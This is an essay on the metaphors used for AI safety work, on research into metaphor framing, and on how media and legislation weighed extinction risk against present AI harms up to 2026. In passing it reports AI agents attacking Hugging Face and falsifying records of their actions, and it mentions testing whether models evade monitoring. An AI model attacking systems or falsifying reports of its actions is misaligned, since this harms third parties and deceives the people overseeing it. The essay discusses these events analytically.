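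In computer security, "attacker" and "defender" literally describe what people do. Hugging Face's staff, for example, were defending their servers in July 2026. The words become metaphors when someone applies them to all of humanity, or to work such as writing tests and reading a model's records.

### Battle plans, hobbits and doomers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used several of these images. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that he wanted to start making "a battle plan" to defeat the risks of AI, and that he believed humanity could prevail. But the title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. In that image, the danger is humanity's own immaturity rather than an attacker.

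Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), opens with a side plot from *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree who is wise but very slow, to defend his forest from an army that is cutting it down. Amodei uses the scene to contrast the speed of AI with the slowness of legislation, but he doesn't say what the army stands for. The closest match would be the companies racing to build more powerful AI, including his own. For regulation, he says the best analogy at present is with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and he asks for rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

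OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", which is also a military phrase. It suggests an adversary who could have hit the target and chose to miss, which nobody believes about those agents. Other speakers cast the public as the defenders. John Sherman, who runs a group that campaigns on AI risk, wants "an army of surrogates", ordinary people who would talk about the danger in their own communities, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article from spring 2026.

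Critics and supporters have other names for safety workers. "Doomer" directs attention to a speaker's temperament, so listeners may ask why he is gloomy before they ask whether he is right. A prophet's credibility depends on the disaster arriving, so if safety workers help avert a catastrophe, their warnings will look like false prophecy. A whistleblower reports wrongdoing by an employer, so the label suits people who leave a company and warn about it, as Coxon did in September 2026. Unlike "defender", it implies that the company did something wrong. It also suggests a specific remedy, legal protection for employees who speak out.

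Research on AI metaphors has mostly dealt with metaphors for the machines. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies and the policies each one brings to mind, and all 55 describe AI rather than the people who work on its safety. Some of these analogies, such as AI as a weapon, an alien or a demon, still seem to call for defenders, while the analogy of AI as a product calls for safety standards. The public uses both kinds. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 Americans' metaphors for AI, which included a wolf in sheep's clothing and an assistant whose work needs oversight.

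### One job described four ways

Suppose a woman at an AI company tests each new model before release. She checks whether it would help someone make a biological weapon and whether it tries to evade the company's monitoring. The table describes her job in four ways.

| Description | Where the danger comes from | Policies that seem natural | Experts who seem relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: she guards humanity against a hostile machine | An enemy | Secrecy, emergency powers, stronger defensive AI, staying ahead of rivals | Security officials, military planners, researchers inside the companies |
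| Building inspection: she checks whether the structure is safe to open | A builder who cuts corners | Published standards, permits, independent inspectors, liability | Engineers, auditors, lawyers |
| Public health: she looks for harms that could spread | Exposure across a population | Incident reporting, prevention, protection for the people most at risk | Epidemiologists, statisticians, social scientists |
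| Firefighting: she stands ready to put out a blaze | An accident that has already begun | Alarms, drills, emergency shutdown, response teams | Incident responders, system operators |

These descriptions of a safety worker differ most in what they imply about her employer. If she is an inspector, people will ask why the builder pays her salary and whether she can close the site. The same arrangement attracts less suspicion if she is a guard, because guards normally work for whoever they protect. But the inspection comparison is weak in another way, since a building doesn't try to fool the inspector, and some of the agents at OpenAI falsified records of their actions. The public health comparison suits harms that build up gradually, including several present harms, better than a sudden takeover. The firefighting comparison assumes that somebody will be alive to respond after the fire starts.

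People can also become attached to a role. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, retell a case from the criminal justice scholar Kelling, in which a serial rapist attacked 11 girls over 15 months. The police had information that might have prevented some of the attacks, but they kept it secret to trap their suspect. Kelling argued that they neglected their duty to warn the community because they saw themselves as hunters. An AI company that saw itself mainly as a defender might keep a dangerous flaw secret for similar reasons, whereas people would normally expect a health agency to publish a warning.

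Maas's institutional example is the American military, which for more than a decade treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict beside land, sea, air and space. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this framing expanded the military's part in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. It is hard to know how much the word contributed, because the armed forces had other reasons to want that role.

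### What experiments on metaphor have found

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study of crime is the best-known evidence that metaphors affect policy preferences. In their first experiment, 485 students read about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Among those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 percent of participants named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

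In a second experiment, the reports differed by a single word and the gap was similar, with 71 percent of people who read "beast" favouring enforcement, compared with 54 percent of those who read "virus". The effect disappeared when people supplied a synonym for one of the words before reading a report without the metaphor. It also disappeared in another version of the study, when the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret the facts that follow. But most people favoured enforcement whichever word they read, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority.

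Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the effect in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* The first had 253 Dutch participants, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans. The researchers added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". In the largest experiment, enforcement was the first choice of 53 percent of people who read "beast", 55 percent who read "virus" and 56 percent who read "problem". In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the metaphor.

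The dispute is partly about how researchers classify the answers. Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five measures from a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, instead of letting them propose their own, and counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* reports that a repeat of the original studies did find the effect. It also reports that Americans associated neighbourhood watch with enforcement in 2011 but with reform by 2014. Counting it as enforcement would therefore blur a real difference between the groups. Still, an effect is not very robust if it depends on how people understand one of five options.

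Experiments on cancer metaphors raise a more specific worry for AI safety. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz reported in *The war on prevention* (2014) that people who read about cancer as an enemy were less inclined to limit behaviour that raises their risk, such as eating red meat or drinking alcohol, and no more inclined to seek monitoring or treatment. They may have been less willing to limit such behaviour because self-restraint does not feel like fighting. Hauser told Cancer Today that five key words in a paragraph were enough to produce the result, though he called the studies small.

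*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2019) reports four later experiments, with 971 people in total, that compared stories about a patient's "battle" with stories that used a journey metaphor or none. Battle language made treatment seem harder by 0.23 standard deviations on average, although the difference was statistically reliable in only two of the four. In one experiment it also made people slightly more fatalistic about preventing cancer (2.53 against 2.24 on a five-point scale), but 19 percent of the battle group had dropped out before that question, compared with 11 percent of the journey group. Battle language did not make people more vigilant. When they imagined finding a worrying symptom, 33 percent of the battle group and 30 percent of the journey group gave answers that suggested they would delay seeing a doctor.

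In AI, the equivalent of self-restraint is building more slowly, or not building some systems at all. If the cancer results carried over, people who thought of AI safety as a battle would find it easier to support better defensive AI than a pause. *The war on prevention* also suggests a way to avoid this, because healthy restraint was more appealing when the text presented it as a way of fighting the enemy.

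War metaphors have been more effective for climate change. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* describes a study in which Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock gave 3,000 Americans a short fictional news article about a "war" or a "race" against climate change. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk, and were more willing to change their behaviour, than those who read the race version. People who read a version with neither metaphor tended to fall in between, so part of the gap may come from the race metaphor's weakness.

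In a smaller test reported in *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) gave 126 Americans either a war version or a neutral one. The war version made both parties' supporters more afraid, Republicans especially, but it changed attitudes to climate action mainly among Democrats. A metaphor can evidently frighten people without changing their attitudes. Similarly, *Exploring pandemic metaphors in educational contexts* cites an experiment in which war language about Covid did not by itself make people accept warlike claims about the pandemic; their politics and news sources mattered more.

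Reviews that pool many experiments find modest effects. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* put the average correlation between metaphorical wording and attitude change at 0.07, which would account for about half a percent of the variation in attitudes. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) found larger effects when a text developed a metaphorical idea than when it used isolated metaphorical words. So a passing reference to a "battle plan" probably matters less than a long story about humanity under siege. *Real, but Limited*, a review of 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds, found medium-sized effects on attitudes, small ones when people heard competing frames, as anyone who follows AI policy constantly does, and negligible ones on behaviour.

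Nobody appears to have tested these metaphors on AI safety workers. A good test would give people the four descriptions of the same job, along with a plain one, and ask how much power the tester should have, who should pay her and whether the company should be allowed to release its model. The last two questions matter most because they would show whether defender language makes people less likely to hold the company responsible.

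### What defenders gain from the description

Supporters of this language hope it will attract recruits. Amodei thinks people need "something inspiring to fight for", but he was explaining why he had written an earlier essay about AI's benefits, not suggesting that defending against its dangers would inspire people. Medicine offers some support for the hope that fighting language attracts recruits. Schwarz, who criticizes battle metaphors for cancer, said in USC's *Cancer as a journey, not a battle* that they seem to motivate people to donate to research. Hauser and Schwarz cite a trial in which young patients who played a video game about battling cancer kept to their treatment better, and they note that some patients take pride in being fighters. Fighting language may do more for people already committed to a cause than for people deciding whether to care about it.

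A sense of duty to humanity could also give employees the courage to disagree with their managers. An employee who thinks she is guarding the public has a reason to object when the company ignores her report, whereas one who considers herself a product tester may feel that her job was done once she filed it. But the same sense of duty can keep people in a company they distrust, because leaving would feel like abandoning the people they protect.

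The third claimed benefit is public participation. Sherman told Transformer that the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference". Persuading them would address the helplessness that makes extinction warnings so ineffective at prompting action, but only if ordinary people had a part in the defence. People who hear that a few brilliant researchers are protecting humanity may reasonably conclude that they have nothing left to do.

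### Guardians who appoint themselves

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, asks who gave these defenders their authority in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), his response to Amodei's September proposals for slowing AI development. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and calls him the "less-bad-AI-guy" among the heads of AI companies, but argues that good intentions are no reason to let the industry design its own supervision. He also observes that whether readers see responsible leadership or more of the same in Amodei's essay will depend on whether they already consider him the good guy or a huckster.

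One proposal was to place outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if the company's funders matched those salaries, they would hardly be independent. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

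METR's part in investigating the Hugging Face attack supports both sides, since the findings embarrassed OpenAI but did not cover questions that the agreement with the company excluded. An inspector with legal powers would not have needed the company's consent. Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei called for binding rules under which models that fail safety tests could not stay on the market. Karpf's better point is that a company shouldn't have the main say in what those rules contain.

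The defenders are also a small circle. According to Transformer, the field grew from the belief that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anyone's help or permission. Its members preferred private meetings with executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts on the community's biggest mistakes, insularity was one of the two most common complaints. The field has few women, especially in technical jobs, and few people whom AI has already harmed, such as victims of sexual deepfakes.

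Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, defends a narrower approach. He told Transformer that a popular movement might drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw bigger crowds, such as stopping data centres, and might damage the field's reputation for expertise. Those concerns give specialists a reason to keep working on specialist problems, but not the right to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

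The defender metaphor can also justify building dangerous technology. If an enemy is bound to get a weapon, defenders will want it first, and several AI companies have reasoned similarly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, as Transformer notes. In the survey of safety experts, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to people very worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies, in which case "you might think that something was going wrong."

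The argument for building first has some merit, because a careful company might discover how to make AI safe, set standards that others copy, and have more influence over legislation than a critic outside the industry. But it might also speed up the race it meant to slow down, and its leaders can always say that stopping would leave the field to someone worse. The argument is therefore convincing only if they say in advance what they would refuse to build and let someone else check whether they kept their word.

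### Apocalyptic language and violence

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed other AI executives and their home addresses. He had reportedly posted on an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack he had told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race.

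Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. She cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity, and Ted Kaczynski, who justified nearly twenty years of bombings by arguing that modern technology had to be destroyed. She says the Islamic State has similarly used the idea of the end of days to set aside ordinary moral rules.

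These cases show that some violent people believed in a coming catastrophe, but they don't show how often the belief leads to violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attacked anyone. Transformer adds that decades of climate warnings have not produced the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison with climate change is reassuring but not conclusive, because a belief can contribute to a few attacks even if nearly everyone who holds it is peaceful.

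Most people accept that someone may use force against an attacker to save other people's lives. A person who takes the defender metaphor literally, and casts a company executive as the attacker, can apply that principle to him. If the same person saw the executive as a negligent builder, the obvious response would be to have him inspected, sued or prosecuted.

Safety groups have clearly rejected violence. PauseAI condemned the attack on Altman's home and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted ways with Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted those words. Much of the online applause for the attack came from people outside the AI safety community, and Transformer connects that applause to wider anger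 at billionaires. It argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet. This fits the finding that frightened people respond best when they know something effective they can do.

In January, three months before the attack, Amodei criticized "doomerism", by which he meant both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. He wrote that this caused a backlash, which polarized the subject and left politicians more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks. He also rejected the idea that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake. Abrams quotes his call for sober, factual discussion with approval, although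 she lists a warning from Anthropic among her examples of apocalyptic narratives.

Calmer language would not satisfy every critic. In *Frontier Panic*, the geographer Wakefield (2026) objects to what she calls the "savior micromanager", an authority who announces a catastrophe and gains power by holding it back. She finds this figure in technical talk of thresholds and safeguards as well as in prophecies of extinction. She compares it to the climate politics of the 2010s, which she thinks used projected disasters to justify having experts manage everyone's lives.

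Wakefield is right that experts can gain power from a danger whether or not they have judged it correctly. But the same is true of engineers who maintain flood defences, and people respond by making the engineers answerable to someone while still guarding against floods. Her suggestion that fears of AI repeat an old panic is also hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, which she describes in her opening paragraph. An agency like the one Amodei asked for in June would only partly meet her objection, because it would still rely on experts to judge the danger. But unlike a safety team inside a company, those experts would work under laws that voters could change.

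## What news media, governments and laws gave attention to before autumn 2026

Between 2022 and 2024, English-language news outlets wrote far more about AI's effects on jobs, politics and people's rights than about human extinction. Most of the AI laws that American states passed in 2025 and 2026 also concern present harms. Governments gave extinction the most prominence at a summit in Britain in November 2023, but several lost interest in early 2025. After that, protections for children and for victims of sexual deepfakes grew, while protections against discrimination by software mostly shrank.

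### News coverage

An early attempt to test the distraction claim, from late 2023, relied mainly on Google search data. It compared interest in existential risk with interest in present harms and the people who campaign against them, adjusting for the general rise of interest in AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about 0.3. Most other topics barely changed. The calculation assumed that no hidden cause affected two topics at once, which is hard to believe because the same journalists covered all of them that year. The results are still some evidence against a large, immediate loss of interest in present harms.

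In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o summarise the negative effects of AI in each article and sort the summaries into categories. The "existential risks" category included the end of the human race, loss of control over AI, and misaligned systems. The table gives each category's share of the 16,312 articles that mentioned a negative effect. One article could fall into several categories.

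| Subject | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material and sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

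Existential risks appeared in about a seventh as many articles as societal risks, but in almost four times as many as environmental ones. The case that the press neglected AI's use of energy and water is therefore stronger than the case that it neglected jobs. These shares cover the whole period at once, so they cannot show whether extinction stories displaced coverage of other subjects when the extinction warnings peaked in 2023.

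In a few categories, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels differed from the human coders' labels, though most of the errors were plausible alternatives. The team obtained about a quarter of the articles it tried to collect because of paywalls and dead links.

The way a study categorizes risks can greatly change its estimate of extinction coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of risks, which put extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbot mistakes. That category appeared in 20 percent of American articles, so treating it as a measure of extinction coverage would give nearly three times the figure from the 27-country study. Within the category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about unreliable systems, while right-leaning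 ones wrote about catastrophe and loss of control.

Coverage of present harms is just as hard to count. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 25 percent from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets often meant bias against conservatives, whereas left-leaning ones wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. More coverage of "discrimination" would therefore not necessarily help the people critics of extinction talk have in mind.

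Only a study that follows one debate over time can show whether attention to long-term risks displaces attention to short-term ones. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) does this for Sweden, using argumentative texts about AI. It found that the emphasis on short-term risks had increased since the release of ChatGPT, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. However, long-term risks hardly featured in the texts, so they had little chance to displace anything. A similar study of Britain or the United States, where warnings about long-term risks were much more prominent, would be a harder test.

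### Speeches, hearings and official documents

Members of parliament have talked more about AI each year, and especially about AI and work. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a Google model to pick out the speeches about work. A human coder agreed with the model about relevance in 97.8 percent of 538 test cases.

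The share of speeches that mentioned AI rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of those that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19 to 0.57 percent, while speeches on other AI subjects grew from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent. Chueri and Törnberg did not count mentions of existential risk, which could have risen or fallen within those totals.

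More talk about work did not always mean more concern for workers. Of the policy responses speakers proposed, 55 percent were investment and other help for AI adoption, 22 percent regulation or restriction, 21 percent training, and 2 percent compensation for people who lose out. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. If anything, hope for economic growth crowded out discussion of AI's harms in these speeches.

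*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) also argues that, in US Senate hearings, promises about AI's benefits pushed aside harms that AI was already causing, such as automated scams aimed at older people. Leach analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony, much of it from technology companies. Witnesses promised that AI would help cure cancer and stop climate change, and senators often repeated these hopes without the witnesses' qualifications.

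She identifies themes in the testimony but does not measure how much time each subject received. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so the senators did not ignore present harms. But her study suggests that critics may have been wrong to blame speculation about AI's dangers rather than its benefits. The largest promise she quotes, that advanced AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, who also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A listener could come away from the same testimony both more afraid of the distant future and more excited about it, without learning anything more about scams.

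Official documents concentrate on subjects that regulators already know. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and proposals, most of them American. According to the map, they most often deal with security flaws, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and transparency. They least often deal with AI welfare, interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

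That gives some support to Gebru and her colleagues, who complained in 2023 about the concentration of power. But the subjects at the top of the list are ordinary regulatory concerns, and extinction is not among them. A language model classified the documents, and it tended to count a risk as covered whenever a document used governance vocabulary. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that, for the pilot version, the researchers chose that model by comparing five candidates with human reviewers on only six documents. The map also gives a failed proposal the same weight as a law.

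### The main measures, 2023 to August 2026

The table sorts the main measures by purpose. It includes vetoes, repeals and delays because listing only successes would make every cause appear to be advancing.

| Period | Aimed at catastrophe | Aimed at present harms | Aimed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Bletchley summit | Bills in Congress on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, none passed that year | US executive order on AI; Britain founds its AI Safety Institute |
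| 2024 | California legislature passes SB 1047; governor vetoes it | Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination; Californian laws on deepfakes | EU AI Act enters into force |
| 2025 | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | US TAKE IT DOWN Act; chatbot laws in California and New York; EU abandons its AI liability proposal | President Trump revokes the 2023 order and later challenges state AI laws; Britain renames its institute; EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
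| January to August 2026 | Illinois legislature passes SB 315 | 14 states pass laws on companion chatbots; Colorado weakens its law; EU postpones rules for high-risk uses but bans "nudification" tools | EU AI Office gains full powers over general-purpose models |

Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Thorstad describes it as a summit on existential risk, and the agenda largely supports this description. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and unemployment. This division of labour was sensible only if those bodies did address these issues. In the declaration they signed at Bletchley,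 28 countries and the European Union warned of "catastrophic" harm, but they also mentioned privacy, fairness and bias.

Two days before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that covered both kinds of risk. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and federal agencies to address discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Vice President Kamala Harris then said in London that when a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, the threat is existential for him. The United States was therefore taking its broadest action on present harms in the same week that extinction had the most official attention. This is some evidence that governments could handle both kinds of risk at once, though one week shows little about the following years.

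The EU AI Act also covers both. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document them, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) objects that the Act does not directly address human extinction. Its wording does not, but the code of practice that the EU published in July 2025 to help developers comply lists loss of control among the systemic risks they should assess.

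In 2026 the EU delayed the duties on high-risk uses. ComplexDiscovery gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI built into regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, as planned, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them with fines. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* says the office can also demand information and order changes.

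The EU delayed protections for job applicants by 16 months but kept rules that partly concern catastrophe on schedule. This looks like what critics of extinction talk predicted, but the EU gave different reasons for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the language around it was about simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. She thinks the Act regulates too much and calls the changes more cosmetic than real. The same amendment also strengthened policy on other present harms by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

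### What American states passed

California came close to enacting a strong law on catastrophic AI risk in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, after signing 17 bills on generative AI in the preceding month, several of them about deepfakes. The long fight over SB 1047 evidently did not stop the legislature from passing laws on present harms, although nobody can say whether it would have passed more without that fight.

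A year later, California adopted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise the alarm. New York followed with the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) describes both as narrower versions of SB 1047. Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (July 2026) reported that Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill, SB 315, that would require yearly outside audits.

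These measures are a small part of what states do about AI. In 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies, and 20 of them passed. Those 20 most often dealt with health care, chatbots and support for innovation. Only five states considered bills on the most capable models. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws between January and July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots, which imitate friends or partners, and at least six on health insurers' use of AI. The only measure on frontier developers that he lists as enacted in those months protects whistleblowers in Connecticut.

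The number of laws on a subject is a poor guide to their importance, because a single Californian law can affect the companies that build most of the world's leading models, while a dozen chatbot laws may repeat one another. Still, if extinction warnings had dominated the states' agendas, a much larger share of their laws would address that risk.

The states have also moved away from broad laws on automated decisions. In 2024 Colorado passed the country's most ambitious one, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when software helped decide who got a job, a loan or a home. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notices and disclosure, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine, which lobbies for startups, attributes the change to legal and political pressure, including a lawsuit that the US Justice Department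 joined. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026.

Between 2024 and 2026, laws on catastrophic risk advanced while the broadest law on discrimination was scaled back. This is the best evidence in the legislative record for the distraction claim. But opponents of AI regulation were pressuring Colorado's legislators, and Engine mentions no rival bill on extinction. SB 1047 and Colorado's first law also both required reasonable care, and the laws that succeeded them rely mainly on disclosure. A general turn against strict regulation explains both changes better than competition between the two kinds of law does.

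Connecticut comes closest to a real case of exchanging broad AI rules for narrower ones about frontier AI. After twice failing to pass a broad law on developers and users of AI, its legislators adopted SB 5 in 2026, which combines the whistleblower protections with rules on chatbots and young people's safety. A narrow provision about frontier AI did replace part of the broader plan, but that plan had already failed before SB 5 was adopted, and most of what Engine describes in the new law has nothing to do with extinction.

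### Paris and the turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. This ended both the requirement to report safety tests and the order's instructions on discrimination and other present harms.

Three weeks later, France hosted the next major summit, in Paris, and called it the AI Action Summit instead of the AI Safety Summit. Its closing statement gave more space to work, the environment and inequality between countries than the Bletchley declaration had. The United States and Britain did not sign it. Governments and companies announced very large investments in AI at the summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also criticized European rules on privacy and online content, which concern present harms.

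In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, because it saw no prospect of agreement. This was a clear loss for policy on present harms, and it came as European leaders were talking less about extinction and more about growth.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute had grown out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money, and its early remit included AI's effects on society as well as misuse and loss of control. After the change, it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute, which puts its budget at about £66 million a year, continued to study loss of control, as its 2026 tests show. The change therefore removed bias,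 a present harm, from its work, but kept catastrophic risks and added other harms that already have victims.

The American institute was much smaller, with about $10 million from Congress in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Officials in both countries dropped the word "safety" but kept much of the work on disasters that people might cause with AI. National security had replaced extinction as the accepted reason for that work. Brennen reports that by July 2026 the administration had restricted or delayed the release of some advanced models on security grounds.

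### Whether present harms gained

If extinction talk had been holding back action on present harms, such action should have become easier after the Paris summit, and for some harms it did. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which since May 2026 has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours. But senators had introduced the bill in June 2024, eight months before the summit, and it had support from both parties from the start.

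The number of laws on children's use of chatbots has grown even faster. California and New York passed the first two on companion chatbots in 2025, and 14 more states had followed by July 2026. Republicans had full control of government in eight of those 14 states, and Democrats in six. Most of the laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and protections against self-harm. Oregon's law lets individuals sue. The Future of Privacy Forum links legislators' interest to court cases and widely reported incidents in which chatbots allegedly encouraged young people to consider suicide. Those cases would probably have prompted legislators to act regardless of the debate about superintelligence.

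In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but called for federal law to leave child safety and data centres to the states. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to concentrate on those subjects, although both would have attracted attention anyway. By July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025.

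Policy on present harms did not gain overall from the decline in talk of extinction. Children and victims of sexual deepfakes gained protection, in areas where people in both parties recognise the harm and the victims are identifiable. People who face race or sex discrimination by software mostly lost ground, as did people seeking compensation in Europe. Meanwhile, laws on catastrophic risk continued to advance in California and New York. The pattern fits a contest between regulation and rapid growth, in which action on some present harms had stronger support than action on others.

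Extinction talk may still have had an effect before 2025. It might have used up goodwill that could have gone to a discrimination law, or helped provoke the backlash that Amodei describes, which would have damaged both causes. Counting bills cannot settle this, but interviewing the legislators and staff who decided which bills to drop might.

### African governments without much extinction talk

By contrast, extinction hardly features in African governments' AI policies. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements published between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They graded how much each government or the Union emphasised economic development and how much attention it gave to safety.

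| What they graded | High | Medium-high | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development in 14 strategies | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety in 14 strategies | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Development in public statements, 11 governments or bodies | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety in public statements, 11 governments or bodies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Every strategy presents AI as a route to economic development. Nigeria links it to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to become a hub for the continent. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." When safety comes up, governments mostly discuss disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They pay little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural risks, which include concentrated power, weakened democracy and advanced AI that pursues misaligned goals.

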